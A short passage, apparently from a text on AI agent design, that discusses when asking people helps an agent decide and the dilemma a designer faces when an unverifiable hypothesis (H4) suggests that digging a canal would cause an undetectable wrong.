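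Asking works best when the answer could change the agent's decision. A person can tell the agent that a sensor is broken or that a canal would flood a village, and a small trial may reveal a physical danger. But if H4 is true, digging a short stretch of canal would leave no sign of the wrong, and the person the agent asks may know no more about it than the agent does. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what the agent does when an inquiry settles nothing. If the agent goes ahead, considering H4 does nothing to prevent the wrong if H4 is true. If the agent has to wait for an answer, it never digs the canal, so H4 alone is enough to stop the project.
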